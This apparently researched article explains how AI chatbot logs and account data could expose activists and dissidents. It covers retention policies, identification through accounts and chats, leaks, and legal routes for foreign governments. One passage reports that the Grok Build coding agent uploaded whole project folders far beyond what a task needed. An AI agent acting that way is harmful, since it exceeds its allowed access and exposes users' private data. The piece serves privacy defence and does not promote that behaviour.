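Messages to a Telegram bot have led to arrests in Belarus. The bot belonged to Belarusian Hajun, a volunteer project that tracked military movements in the country, and people used it to send photographs of equipment they saw. In February 2025 the project's founder announced that the security services had gained access to the bot, and the founder closed it.

Kiryl, a 31-year-old water utility worker from Maladziečna, was among those the police then came for. He told Nasha Niva in *What is the court's logic in the Hayun case?* that he had sent his photographs and forgotten about them. He has since fled the country. The police could read a message he no longer remembered, on a system he did not control and could not delete it from. Anyone with an old chat log is in the same position, although the bot did not use a language model.

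Belarusian officers also create such records themselves. They join anonymous video chats, steer the conversation towards the government or the war in Ukraine, record what the other person says and then identify them. Human rights organisations had documented at least 12 such cases by December 2025, according to EUAA's *Operational methods and surveillance*. The same source lists linked phone numbers and internet addresses among the means of identifying people who post anonymously, much as in the Yahoo and Twitter cases.

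### The false train crash in Gansu

In May 2023, police in Gansu, China, announced that they had detained a man surnamed Hong for using ChatGPT to write false news. Hong was not a dissident, and *Police in Gansu hold man they say spread fake news* (Zhang, 2023) reports that he wanted advertising money from web traffic. The case is easily mistaken for proof that the Chinese police can see what people type into a foreign assistant, because it involves ChatGPT, an authoritarian government and an arrest.

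The sequence of events suggests that police traced Hong through the accounts that published his articles, not through ChatGPT. Internet police in one district saw an article claiming that a train had killed nine people there, and determined that it was false. According to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Man Uses ChatGPT To Create Fake News, Arrested* (2023), they found versions naming other cities in the province on 21 accounts on a platform run by the search company Baidu. The accounts belonged to a media company in Shenzhen, and Hong was its legal representative. Officers searched his home and computer about ten days after they spotted the article, according to South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT*. Hong then told them that he had fed old news stories into ChatGPT to produce variants that would get past Baidu's check for duplicates.

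The police identified him through the published text, which was posted from accounts that a Chinese company could match to their owner. They learned that he had used ChatGPT from his confession, his computer or both. Nothing in the public reports suggests that they had data from OpenAI or had intercepted his prompts. The police did not say how he had reached ChatGPT, which is unavailable in China without a VPN (Hamilton, 2023, *China arrests ChatGPT user for creating a fake news story*).

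OECD's *Chinese Police Crack Down on AI-Generated Misinformation Online* (2026) describes later cases in Gansu and Henan, where people received warnings and penalties for spreading war reports and disaster news invented with AI. Like Hong, they had published what they made. Chinese prosecutors also use Hong's charge, "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", against activists. An activist's published statement is as public as Hong's train crash story. If they post it from an account in their own name, they can be identified even if the assistant they used is perfectly private.

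### Looking for a dissident's chat log in evidence

Prosecutors already use AI chat logs in ordinary criminal cases. In an American arson case, Justice Department officials cited questions the suspect had asked ChatGPT, according to Tech Policy Press' *When conversations with AI become evidence*. Prosecutors in a Seoul murder trial relied on ChatGPT logs that Landes' *Could It Kill Someone?* describes as "forensically extracted", which suggests that investigators copied them from a device. US investigators have also gone directly to the provider, and Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* describes one such demand to OpenAI.

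Six searches in English, Russian, Chinese and Turkish, up to early December 2026, found no public case of a government using a dissident's AI chat log against them, whether police took the log from a seized device or a provider, including a foreign one, handed it over. With so few searches, and none in Persian or Arabic, they could easily have missed a case that only Iranian or Arab media covered. HRF warns of government requests to OpenAI for such logs but names no instance. OpenAI has made a political user's chats public, but that user was a Chinese police official.

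This should give activists little comfort, judging by how slowly the older cases came out. Yahoo answered the demand for Shi's data in April 2004, and the public learned of it in September 2005, only because the text of the verdict reached human rights groups abroad. Alzabarah was accessing Twitter users' accounts in 2015, and US prosecutors announced charges in November 2019. With a similar four-year delay, a chat log that a provider handed over in 2025 might not become public until 2029.

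Many such cases would never come to light. Chinese courts try state secrets cases in closed hearings, and in Russia an FSB officer could decline to explain his methods even in a dispute over a $40 fine. A provider may be ordered not to tell the user. Investigators can also use a log to find a witness or a second phone, then show the judge only the evidence they got from that source.

If each case had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public within a few years, independently of the others, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 59 per cent for five cases (0.9 to the fifth power), 12 per cent for twenty and about half of one per cent for fifty. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and may well be too high for a country with closed trials. On these numbers, the lack of a public case is decent evidence against governments doing this routinely, but almost no evidence against their having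 done it a few times.

The lack of reported cases is also stronger evidence in some countries than in others. Mediazona checked the websites of nearly all the relevant Russian courts for charges under Article 13.53, and Glukhikh's lawyer talked to reporters throughout the case. If Russian prosecutors regularly relied on ChatGPT logs, somebody would probably have noticed, but nobody can check Chinese state security trials in the same way.

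The lack of a known case is even weaker evidence that police haven't used assistant logs from a seized phone. An assistant's history would be one item among thousands of messages and photographs, and neither the police nor a reporter would have much reason to single it out, so police may already have used one without anyone outside the case hearing of it. The officers who copied everything on Glukhikh's phone went through his Google searches. If he had asked an assistant about Azov instead and stayed logged in to its app, they could have read the question and the answer just as easily.

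## What providers store and how it is tied to a person

An activist who pastes an arrest statement into an assistant can delete the chat later, but providers differ in how much they then erase. The table sets out the rules for personal accounts. Its main sources are OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's privacy pages for Gemini, Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025) and the *Terms of Service* (2026) of SpaceXSI, which runs Grok. Gaps in SpaceXSI's terms are filled from the answers for users in xAI (2025), published before the company changed its name twice. The training defaults for ChatGPT and Claude are as of December 2025, when Fowler reviewed the settings for The Washington Post in *Your AI chatbot keeps a file on you*.

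| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Meta AI | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules as of | 19 November 2026 | 10 July 2026 | 5 May 2026 | 16 December 2025; Incognito Chat, May 2026 | 27 October 2026; saved and flagged chats, May 2025 |
| Saved chats last | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them | 18 months; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | No fixed period | Until the user deletes them |
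| After deletion | Off OpenAI's systems within 30 days | Off Anthropic's systems within 30 days | Google removes the chat, except copies that reviewers have read | Gone from the user's view; no deadline for erasure | Up to 30 days |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | Never used for training | 72 hours | Incognito Chat: not saved, according to Meta | Up to 30 days |
| Training | Yes, unless the user turns it off | The user chooses; if yes, up to 5 years without the user's identity | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Yes | Yes, unless a logged-in user turns it off |
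| Human review | Authorised staff and contractors | Some staff | Staff and contractors; copies last up to 3 years | Yes, in some cases | Authorised staff |
| Flagged chats | Longer if security or the law requires it | Text up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 | Longer for security and abuse prevention | Longer, case by case | Longer for safety, security or legal reasons |

### What deletion leaves behind

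Suppose the activist pasted the statement on 5 December 2026 and deleted the chat the next day. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok should all have erased it by 5 January 2027. But if Claude's automated checks flagged it as breaking the rules, Anthropic may keep the text until December 2028 and the checks' score until December 2033. If a reviewer read it in Gemini, Google may keep a copy, detached from his account, until December 2029. If he forgot to delete the chat, Gemini would remove it by default in June 2028, while ChatGPT and Claude would keep it for as long as his account existed.

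Deleting a chat may also leave an uploaded document behind. ChatGPT can save the file separately, in a part of the account called Library or Space, where it stays until the user deletes it too. Similarly, OpenAI says that disconnecting a mailbox or cloud folder from ChatGPT stops future access but leaves the data in any conversation that already used it.

Rating an answer can also make a provider keep data for longer. When a user clicks thumbs down in Claude, Anthropic keeps the data sent with that feedback for five years. In Gemini, feedback can send Google the last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files, for human review, and Google keeps this material for up to three years. It is therefore safer for an activist not to rate a bad translation of a witness's account.

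Meta is the least definite about how long it keeps chats. In its instructions for deleting everything, it says the chats will no longer appear in the user's history, but it sets no date for removing them from its servers. According to Clark (2023), in *Privacy Matters*, users can also type "/reset-ai" in WhatsApp, Messenger or Instagram to delete what they told the assistant, again without a deadline. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, still had Meta's case-by-case wording on file in August 2026. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a study of six US developers' policies, found that some developers kept chats indefinitely and that the policies often left out essential information.

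Meta also offers what could be the strongest protection in the table, Incognito Chat, which *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* announced in May 2026 for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. Meta says the feature processes prompts in a sealed environment that the company can't see into, and saves no conversations. If that is right, there is no chat log for anyone to demand later. Outsiders are supposed to be able to check the system through public logs, but TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that a security firm examined 40 sections in May and found that none had moved beyond its starting state. This shows that outside checking was not yet working as intended, but not that Meta could read the chats. Meta was still rolling out the feature in August, so an activist may not have it.

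For most people, temporary chats are the simplest improvement, because they expire even if the user forgets about them. Whether a chat is kept for 72 hours or 30 days may matter to someone who expects to be arrested this week. Neither limit helps if the police take the phone while the chat is still open.

### From account to name

An account can identify its owner even if no chat contains a name. The email address is the most direct link for anyone who already knows it. OpenAI (2026) asks lawyers who seek user data in civil cases for something that identifies the account, such as an email address, and warns that a name, an internet address or a phone number may not be enough. A group that signs up with the email address on its press releases therefore gives its opponents the most useful detail for finding its account. An address used only for this account is harder to guess, but the email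 company may have the activist's phone number as a recovery contact.

Many countries, including Russia, require identification to buy a SIM card, so the operator's files link a phone number to a name. The number can also reveal a ChatGPT account to people who know it. ChatGPT users can upload their address books, and OpenAI will tell them if a contact signs up later, according to its *Korea privacy policy*. A former colleague who now works for the government could learn this way that an activist has an account. OpenAI receives the numbers in scrambled form, without the names, but it may process the number of someone who has never used ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2026).

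People use Meta AI on WhatsApp through an account tied to a phone number. Clark wrote that using the assistant does not link a WhatsApp account to the same person's Facebook or Instagram account. That helps someone who is anonymous on Instagram, as long as they haven't linked the accounts in Meta's settings.

A paid subscription adds billing details to the provider's records and creates another record at the bank. If an activist pays with a local card, the bank's record is in his own country. Police can see a monthly payment to OpenAI on his statement and learn that he has an account without requesting data from an American company.

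The internet address, combined with the time, can lead to a household or an office, as it did with Shi Tao's newspaper. A VPN replaces that address with its own, but only while it is connected. If the activist opens the assistant once before the VPN starts, the provider may record his home connection alongside a month of logins made through the VPN. Google reduces location data to a general area before storing it with Gemini chats. The area covers more than three square kilometres and has at least 1,000 users. This hides a flat in a city quite well, but it still greatly narrows the search for someone who knows the user's occupation.

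An OpenAI privacy clause archived by ConductAtlas lists the device's name, identifiers, operating system and browser among the data the company collects. Device names often include the owner's first name, which an activist can change in a minute. The identifiers are harder to change and could let a provider connect two accounts used on the same phone. Gemini's mobile app can also collect contacts, call and message logs and a list of installed apps, so using the website in a browser exposes less.

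Logging in to an AI assistant with another company's account can transfer personal data from that account. A Grok user who logs in with X agrees that SpaceXSI may import the user's profile, date of birth, location, usage data and earlier Grok conversations on X. The terms also cover posts from protected accounts that the user can view, so an activist who follows a friend's protected account could bring the friend's posts into his Grok account.

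If someone signs up for Grok with a work email address and the employer has a business subscription, SpaceXSI may link the account to that subscription. The employer's administrator can then read and control the account. A lecturer at a state university should not use her university address, even for harmless questions.

Identity checks can undo all the other precautions. OpenAI's Korean policy covers information that users give the company or a vendor to establish their identity or age. If a user provides a passport, his pseudonymous account is now linked to his legal name, and the vendor may have seen it too. An activist who is asked for identification can still abandon the account, but its existing chats will remain until he deletes them.

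Some assistants also work without an account. Google does not associate signed-out Gemini chats with a Google account, but it still processes the user's internet address and browser type. Signed-out Grok users give Grok's provider full rights to train on their text where the law permits, and in some regions they can't opt out. Accepting training to avoid using an account may be reasonable for a short statement that will soon be public, since training on it reveals little, but it is a bad choice for a witness interview.

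### How two harmless chats identify their author

The chats themselves can identify someone who has taken care to hide their identity. Suppose a chemistry teacher in a town of 50,000 people opens an account through a VPN, with a new email address and a false name. On Monday she asks for a quiz on acids for her ninth-grade class at a school in the town. On Thursday she asks for help with a toast because her sister is getting married in the town on Saturday.

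Neither request would interest the police. But the town has perhaps ten chemistry teachers, and the education department has a list of them. If six couples marry that Saturday, and each couple has three siblings between them, 18 people have a sibling getting married. The teacher is in both groups. The chance that one of the other nine teachers also has a sibling getting married that day is about 9 × 18 / 50,000, or one in 300. Anyone with the log and the two local lists can be fairly sure who she is.

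A woman's stored chats might include a quiz for school and a toast for her family, which together reveal who she is to someone reading them. If she has also used the account to shorten an unsigned statement about an arrest, that reader now knows who worked on it. If she had used a separate account for the statement, the quiz and the toast would still identify her, but they would not lead to the statement unless something else connected the accounts. It also matters whether a provider detaches stored chats from the account one by one, because a reader who can't tell that the quiz and the toast came from the same person can't combine them to identify her.

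### Memory

Memory features do some of that combining in advance. The teacher's account might contain a short list with her subject, her town and her sister's wedding. An investigator could then find those details without reading hundreds of chats.

Fowler suggests asking the assistant to "roast me based on my chat history" as a quick test of what it remembers. An officer holding an unlocked phone could ask a similar question and get a summary of its owner in a few seconds. The summary may also be wrong. ChatGPT's memory incorrectly recorded that Fowler owned a spin studio, which was harmless for a newspaper columnist, but a false note that someone organises protests would be harder to explain under interrogation.

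Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats when Memory is on. Gemini stops using a chat to personalise later answers once the user deletes it, and it doesn't use temporary chats for this. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't create memories, but according to OpenAI they can draw on existing ones unless the user turns personalisation off at the start. If an activist asks for an anonymous appeal, the draft could include his city or profession because he mentioned it in an earlier chat. It is safer to turn personalisation off and still check the draft for such details.

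Meta AI lets users delete individual memories, though Meta notes that the assistant may still refer to a deleted detail if the user has recently talked about it. In December 2025 Fowler found no way to stop it from forming memories. Naidu (2025) reports in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's revised policy also covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user, including messages that the user sent them. A colleague who pastes the activist's message into Meta AI can add to Meta's data about him even if he never opens the assistant.

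Switching assistants can transfer the old record to the new provider. Gemini lets people import chats and memories from other services, and Google then treats them like any other Gemini activity, including using them for training. An activist who changes providers for safety should bring only the few instructions he needs and delete the old history.

### What regional blocks add

In Russia, users have to go through more third parties to use an AI assistant. T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can't be reached from Russian internet addresses, and that most Russian users reach them through VPNs, which are getting harder to use. Some also need a foreign phone number to open an account or a foreign card to pay for it.

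The VPN company sees the user's real internet address, when he connects and which services he contacts. As long as it only carries encrypted traffic, it can't read the prompts. But it may keep connection records, and the user has a separate account with it, perhaps with another email address and payment. He has moved part of his trust from a Russian internet company to the VPN company. That's usually worthwhile if he can find out who owns the VPN company and what it stores, but it's risky if he knows only that the app is free.

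If an activist signs up with a number borrowed from a cousin in Armenia, the provider's records may point to the cousin, and she may receive the login codes. A number rented from a website for a single text message doesn't involve a relative, but it is more dangerous because the website can rent the same number to somebody else next month. If the assistant accepts a code sent to that number as proof of ownership, the new customer may be able to get into the account. An activist who has no alternative should at least remove the number from the account afterwards, if the provider allows it.

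Bank cards issued in Russia generally don't work with American companies, so some people buy access through resellers. A reseller who sets up the account knows its first password and may keep control of the email address behind it, which would give him the complete chat history. Other resellers pass prompts through their own servers and can copy each one. A reseller who does this and takes payment by Russian bank transfer also knows the customer's name. Police could then get both the name and the prompts from a reseller in Moscow, without contacting the provider. This risk is inferred from how such businesses work, not from a known case, but it is large enough that a free account of one's own is usually the better choice.

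The provider may then close the account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June (Anthropic, 2026). Use from an unsupported region is one possible reason for a ban, but the company doesn't publish a breakdown, and many of the accounts may have belonged to spammers or fraudsters. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and about one in ten (42,000) succeeded. A Russian activist banned because of their location has a particularly weak appeal, because an honest explanation would confirm that they broke the rules.

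SpaceXSI's terms allow it to suspend or delete an account without notice, including one that has been inactive for more than 120 days. For an activist in pre-trial detention, deletion could erase a dangerous log or the only copy of a useful draft. A ban can be worse than a deletion, because the user may be unable to delete anything while the provider keeps the chats that led to the ban. People who connect from blocked countries should therefore delete chats as they go and always keep copies of their documents outside the assistant.

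### Deleted chats that a court preserved

A court or the company itself can change how long a provider keeps chats. In May 2025 a judge in The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to Malwarebytes' *Your AI chats could be used in court* (2026), the order covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to erase, even though the company had promised deletion under European and Californian privacy law. OpenAI objected that the order made users give up privacy protections. It told users that their training settings still applied, but the 30-day deletion deadline no longer applied to ordinary accounts.

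OpenAI's obligation to keep newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025. It returned to its usual deletion schedule but kept some of the data dating from April to September under restricted access. Someone who deleted a chat in June 2025 saw it disappear from their list and had no reason to suspect that it still existed in August unless they followed the lawsuit.

The newspaper's demand for conversations succeeded too. In November 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million, with identifying details removed, and another judge upheld the order in January 2026. The order put copies in more hands, though lawyers looking for copied newspaper articles are themselves little threat to a dissident. Software that removes names and phone numbers can easily leave in other details that identify someone, such as a description of the only neighbour with a window facing the courtyard.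 Access Now called such access a huge violation of privacy whatever the merits of the lawsuit.

The companies have also lengthened retention themselves. Anthropic (2025) extended it to five years for users who allow training on their chats, and gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to decide whether to allow this. The new period applied to new chats and to old ones that the user resumed, so adding one question to an old chat could extend how long the company kept it.

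Contracts for stronger protection may not last either. Some organisations pay for "zero data retention", under which the provider stores none of their prompts. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, for safety work, despite having such agreements with several business customers. A human rights group that relies on such a contract needs to check it again whenever it switches to a new model.

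The Axios story is mainly about Grok Build, a coding assistant. In July 2026, a researcher found that it was uploading whole project folders to the company's cloud storage. In one test it sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times as much. An activist who asked it to fix a button on a campaign website could also have uploaded the supporters' names and the database password, if they were in the same folder.

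The uploads apparently stopped soon after the researcher published, without users installing an update. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, promised to delete everything uploaded until then, but customers had no evident way to check. Anyone with passwords in those folders still had to change them. A small group is safer keeping code and personal data in separate folders, because an agent can't upload a list it has no access to.

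### Leaks

In January 2025, Wiz found an open DeepSeek database that anyone could read with little skill and no legal order. It held more than a million log entries and contained users' chats, secret keys and technical details of the company's systems, which could have helped an attacker go further. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. The public record doesn't show whether anyone else had copied the chats first, so a dissident who used the service that month should assume that somebody might have.

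The November 2025 data theft from OpenAI's analytics supplier mainly affected users of OpenAI's developer website, not ordinary ChatGPT users. The attacker obtained their contact details and locations and learned which operating systems and browsers they used, details that make a fake email more convincing. An activist might ignore a generic warning about her account but believe one that correctly mentions her city and browser.

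Koi found VPN browser extensions that copied users' prompts and recorded the time and the assistant in use. This is a particular risk for users in countries where AI assistants are blocked, who are especially likely to be looking for a VPN. The extensions made the copies on the user's own computer, so no retention period or temporary chat at OpenAI or Google could have affected them. A separate browser profile with no extensions avoids this problem, and a VPN that runs as its own program is less able to read what happens on a web page.

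In other cases users published the chats themselves, often without meaning to. Until the summer of 2025, someone sharing a ChatGPT conversation could tick a box that let search engines find it. Thousands of chats then appeared in Google results, some with details that identified their authors, and OpenAI withdrew the option. Meta's app had a public feed, and Malwarebytes' *Your Meta AI chats might be public, and it’s not a bug* warned that people's conversations could be visible there. Fowler also found that some users had posted chats by accident. Meta treats public posts separately, so they remain after a user deletes all their chats.

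xAI told Grok users that a search engine might index a shared chat if they posted the link publicly. By August 2025 Google had indexed hundreds of thousands of shared Grok chats. Users can withdraw a link from a page in their account settings, which stops new visitors from opening the chat through it but can't recall a copy that someone has already saved. For a draft that two colleagues need to discuss, pasting the text into Signal with disappearing messages is safer than creating a link.

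## How a government obtains data from a provider abroad

Leaks and shared links expose only some chats, so a prosecutor who wants a particular log has to request it. Suppose a prosecutor in a repressive state has charged the activist with spreading false information about the police, which carries up to five years in prison. Officers took the activist's phone but can't unlock it. The prosecutor wants the ChatGPT log because it may name the neighbour who saw the arrest. He already knows the account's email address, which the group prints on its press releases. But he can't rely on a local order, as Russian police can with Yandex, because OpenAI has no staff in his country for him to threaten.

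### An order from the prosecutor's own court

A foreign agency can try sending an order directly to the provider. OpenAI, for example, runs a web portal for police and other agencies. Under its policy on government requests, it may "in some cases" disclose data based on a foreign order alone, without involving an American judge (OpenAI, 2026). Otherwise, the agency has to go through the US government.

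To qualify, the order must be one that a company in the prosecutor's own country would have to obey, and disclosure must be consistent with US law, international human rights standards and OpenAI's own terms and policies. The local-law condition is easy to meet where judges approve whatever prosecutors request. OpenAI ought to refuse this order under the human rights condition, because the prosecutor wants to imprison a man for describing an arrest. But someone at OpenAI has to realise what the case is about, and the order might contain only an email address, a range of dates and the number of an article in the criminal code. OpenAI doesn't explain in the policy how staff check such orders or which countries' orders they turn down.

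The clause is at least two years old. OpenAI (2024) used almost the same words, so it doesn't reflect a recent loosening.

Google sets similar conditions but ties its human rights condition to the published principles of the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, rights groups, investors and academics. A user can read those principles and argue that Google broke them. Anthropic promises to disclose data only on "valid legal process", except in emergencies, and has no separate rule for foreign governments. Anthropic's *Law Enforcement Requests* asks officers for their agency's country, so foreign police can evidently apply. It is unclear whether Anthropic would accept an order from a court in Minsk, for example. The lack of a separate rule leaves the company free to refuse but makes the outcome harder for a user to predict.

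### What American law forbids

US law treats the words of a conversation (content) differently from records about the account, such as the user's name, payments and login addresses (non-content). The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids American email and cloud companies to give content to a foreign government that has only its own court's order, but it doesn't forbid them to hand over non-content data. A foreign prosecutor might therefore get an activist's login times from a cooperative company without involving the US government, but not the activist's drafts. This gives little protection to someone who writes anonymously, because login data can be enough to identify them, as it was when Chinese police found Shi Tao.

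The Act covers services that carry electronic communications and services that store or process data for the public. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn argues that it applies to chatbots, even though Congress wrote it long before they existed and a chatbot user isn't writing to another person. She points out that for more than twenty years, American courts have treated the traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications, although there is only a computer at the other end. They have also treated typed search queries, which are much like prompts, as content.

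Federal investigators seem to agree. An agent who applied for a warrant for ChatGPT data in 2025 cited the Act, and the FBI has used a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. Pfefferkorn acknowledges that the agent may just have reused his usual template, and the xAI warrant is sealed. She also finds xAI's policy looser than OpenAI's. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives American police any content, while xAI asks for "appropriate legal process", which could be a subpoena.

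Pfefferkorn is writing about American police, but whether the Act covers chats matters even more to someone abroad. If it does, OpenAI would break the law by giving the draft to a foreign prosecutor on the order of a court in his own country. If an American court ruled that it doesn't, the company's own policy would be the main barrier left. Her reading that the Act covers chats is the more convincing one, but dissidents already depend on it being right, and the courts had barely begun to consider the question when she wrote in spring 2026.

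The US constitution gives weaker protection to a foreigner. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in Chatrie v. United States that police carry out a search, and so need a valid warrant, when they obtain a person's phone location data from Google. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* explains that the decision settles much of the uncertainty about data held in the cloud. But in 1990 the same court refused constitutional protection to a Mexican citizen after American agents searched his home in Mexico. An activist who has never been to the United States has a stronger claim under the 1986 Act, which an American appeals court has applied to a foreigner's emails.

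### Through the US government

If OpenAI refuses, the prosecutor can ask for mutual legal assistance, a treaty process in which one state asks another to obtain evidence for it. His justice ministry sends a request to the US Department of Justice. If the department accepts it, American prosecutors ask an American judge for a warrant, which requires probable cause that the log contains evidence of a crime. If the judge issues the warrant, OpenAI gives the data to the American authorities, who pass it on.

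Officials can refuse a request that looks political, and the judge provides another check. The process is also slow. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that such requests took about ten months on average. Governments still use it. An early 2025 edition of Google's *Transparency Report* listed 2,667 "diplomatic legal requests", the category that includes these treaty requests.

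The United States has mutual legal assistance treaties with Russia and China but not with Iran. A country without one can send letters rogatory, in which its court asks an American court for help as a courtesy.

A prosecutor who knows that Washington won't help him punish speech can allege a different crime in his request. Russian courts convicted Alexei Navalny of embezzlement and fraud years before they banned his organisation as extremist. An American official who receives a request about missing charity funds, with bank records attached, has much less reason to suspect persecution. The warrant might then cover every chat from the relevant months, including the one about the arrest.

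The CLOUD Act of 2018 created a faster route for governments that have an agreement with the United States under the law. Their police can send orders for content directly to American providers without an American judge's approval. Britain and Australia have such agreements, and OpenAI lists agreements of this kind among the routes open to foreign authorities. The US attorney general must first certify that the other country's law gives robust protection to privacy and civil liberties. Orders must concern serious crime, and governments may not use them to infringe freedom of speech. A repressive government shouldn't qualify, but that depends on the judgement of the US administration in office.

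### The UN cybercrime convention

In December 2024, the United Nations adopted its Convention against Cybercrime, which Russia had initiated. The convention would oblige member states to help one another collect and share electronic evidence, both for hacking and for any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The activist's alleged offence would qualify because its maximum is five years, but an internet search punishable in Russia only by a fine would not. A repressive state can make more offences qualify by raising their maximum sentences.

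The UN Cybercrime Convention is still far from entering into force. As of 4 December 2026, it had 96 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three as Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam. Russia, China, Iran, Belarus, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela have signed but not ratified. The Russian government planned to send the convention to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’*.

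The United States hasn't signed, so the convention would not oblige it to help the prosecutor get a log from OpenAI's American company. But OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company, and Ireland has signed. If Ireland and the prosecutor's country both ratify, the prosecutor could use the convention to ask Ireland for the log of a dissident who fled to Berlin. Ireland could refuse on the ground of political persecution. If it agreed, the Irish company would still require Irish legal process.

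Some governments already want to add to the convention through a supplementary protocol, which a UN meeting will consider in January 2027. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes the proposals. Russia's draft covers terrorism, extremism, public disorder and offences involving historical content, with a catch-all for other unlawful acts online that cause substantial harm. China's would make it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI, which is roughly what Hong did in Gansu. That offence could also cover an activist who used ChatGPT to shorten a statement that the police call false. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint, and no state has agreed to any of these proposals yet.

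### Claiming an emergency

These routes take time, so a prosecutor may instead claim that someone's life is in danger. OpenAI may disclose data without legal process if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury. The agency has to describe the emergency, explain why there is no time to get an order and show how the data would help. No judge reviews the request beforehand, and the user may not hear of it until afterwards.

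The company seems to be strict about emergency requests. In the second half of 2025 it disclosed data in response to one out of ten. But its 2024 policy allowed emergency disclosure to "law enforcement agencies", and the 2026 version adds "government agencies", which could include an intelligence service or a ministry.

A missing-person case might be a better pretext for an emergency request than the more obvious false bomb threat. Google includes missing persons among its examples of emergencies, along with kidnappings and school shootings. An activist in hiding really is missing, so the police can open a file and attach a letter from his worried mother. To recognize the pretext, the reviewer in California would have to find out that he is hiding from the police.

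### Freezing the log

The prosecutor also risks losing the chats if the activist, or a friend with the password, deletes them. A preservation request asks a provider to set aside a copy while the agency seeks a legal order. OpenAI keeps the copy for 90 days and for another 90 if the agency asks for an extension. It says it may tell the user about the request, but doesn't promise to.

If the activist deleted the chat on 6 December 2026, OpenAI would normally erase it by early January. But if a valid preservation request arrived on 10 December, the company would presumably still have the chat and could keep it until 10 March 2027, or until 8 June with the extension. Deleting a chat therefore protects the user best if he does it long before anyone becomes interested in him.

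Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs* explains that a preservation request covers only data that Google has when it receives the request, not what the user writes later. Anthropic received seven preservation requests in the second half of 2025, covering 29 accounts. The American law on such requests was written for American authorities, and OpenAI's policy leaves it unclear whether a letter from a foreign prosecutor is enough to have data preserved. If the prosecutor's treaty request for the data takes ten months, preserving it for 180 days may not be enough.

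### What a warning is worth

A user who learns of a request in time can hire a lawyer, warn the people named in his chats or leave the country. In its 2024 policy, OpenAI wrote that it "may give" users notice of a request. In the 2026 version, it promises notice before disclosing data unless the law prohibits this, though it can still stay silent in exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency or a hijacked account. Google and Anthropic make similar promises with similar exceptions.

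None of the three companies says which country's law can prohibit it from notifying a user. A repressive state's court can forbid OpenAI to tell the activist, and OpenAI's American lawyers may or may not consider the order binding. Notice also has to reach the right person. Google sends it by email, which doesn't help the activist if he is in jail and can harm him if the police are reading his inbox.

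If an organisation manages the account, Google notifies the administrator instead of the user. Anthropic generally tells agencies that want a business customer's data to ask the customer first. This helps a human rights group with a business account, which can refuse or call a lawyer, but it is bad for a lecturer at a state university, whose employer would receive the request and might willingly comply.

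Attackers can also imitate such a notice. Most activists would be frightened enough to click a link in an email claiming that the government has asked for their data. Google says it never asks for a password in its real notices.

A user who is warned that a government wants their data can challenge the demand in court, as two Americans did. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE’s Tactics* (2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security tried to identify anonymous critics of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. In early March 2026 Reddit told one user that it had received a summons, a demand that the department can issue without a judge's approval. X told another user the same later that month. Both users hired lawyers and went to court, and the department withdrew the summonses.

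The Justice Department then used grand jury subpoenas, which are much harder to fight, to demand names, addresses and banking details. Some of one user's posts contained little more than an expletive about ICE, although her lawyer suspects that the government was interested in another post about where an officer who shot a protester had lived. A former prosecutor told Bloomberg Government that in her 37 years in the job only one individual had tried to have such a subpoena thrown out, and the attempt failed. In late May both users were waiting for a judge's decision. Reddit and X don't usually contest subpoenas themselves, so if they hadn't warned the users, probably nobody would have objected.

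These cases concern social media, but American authorities can also use a subpoena to get a ChatGPT user's name and payment details. That matters to an exile in the United States who criticises the American government, and perhaps to a dissident whose government is friendly with Washington. American intelligence agencies have further powers. Google says that orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act can compel it to hand over content. Companies may publish the number of national security demands they receive only as a range, and OpenAI reported 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025.

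### How often governments ask

Government requests for data have risen steeply from a low level, according to the companies' own counts. OpenAI's summary page, *Trust & transparency*, gives only the number of requests received for the first half of 2026, and its table has no entry for the first half of 2025.

| Company and period | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
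| OpenAI, January–June 2024 | 8; data disclosed in 6 (75%) | 29; disclosed in 18 (62%) | 0 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13; disclosed in 10 (77%) | 57; disclosed in 43 (75%) | 1; disclosed in 1 |
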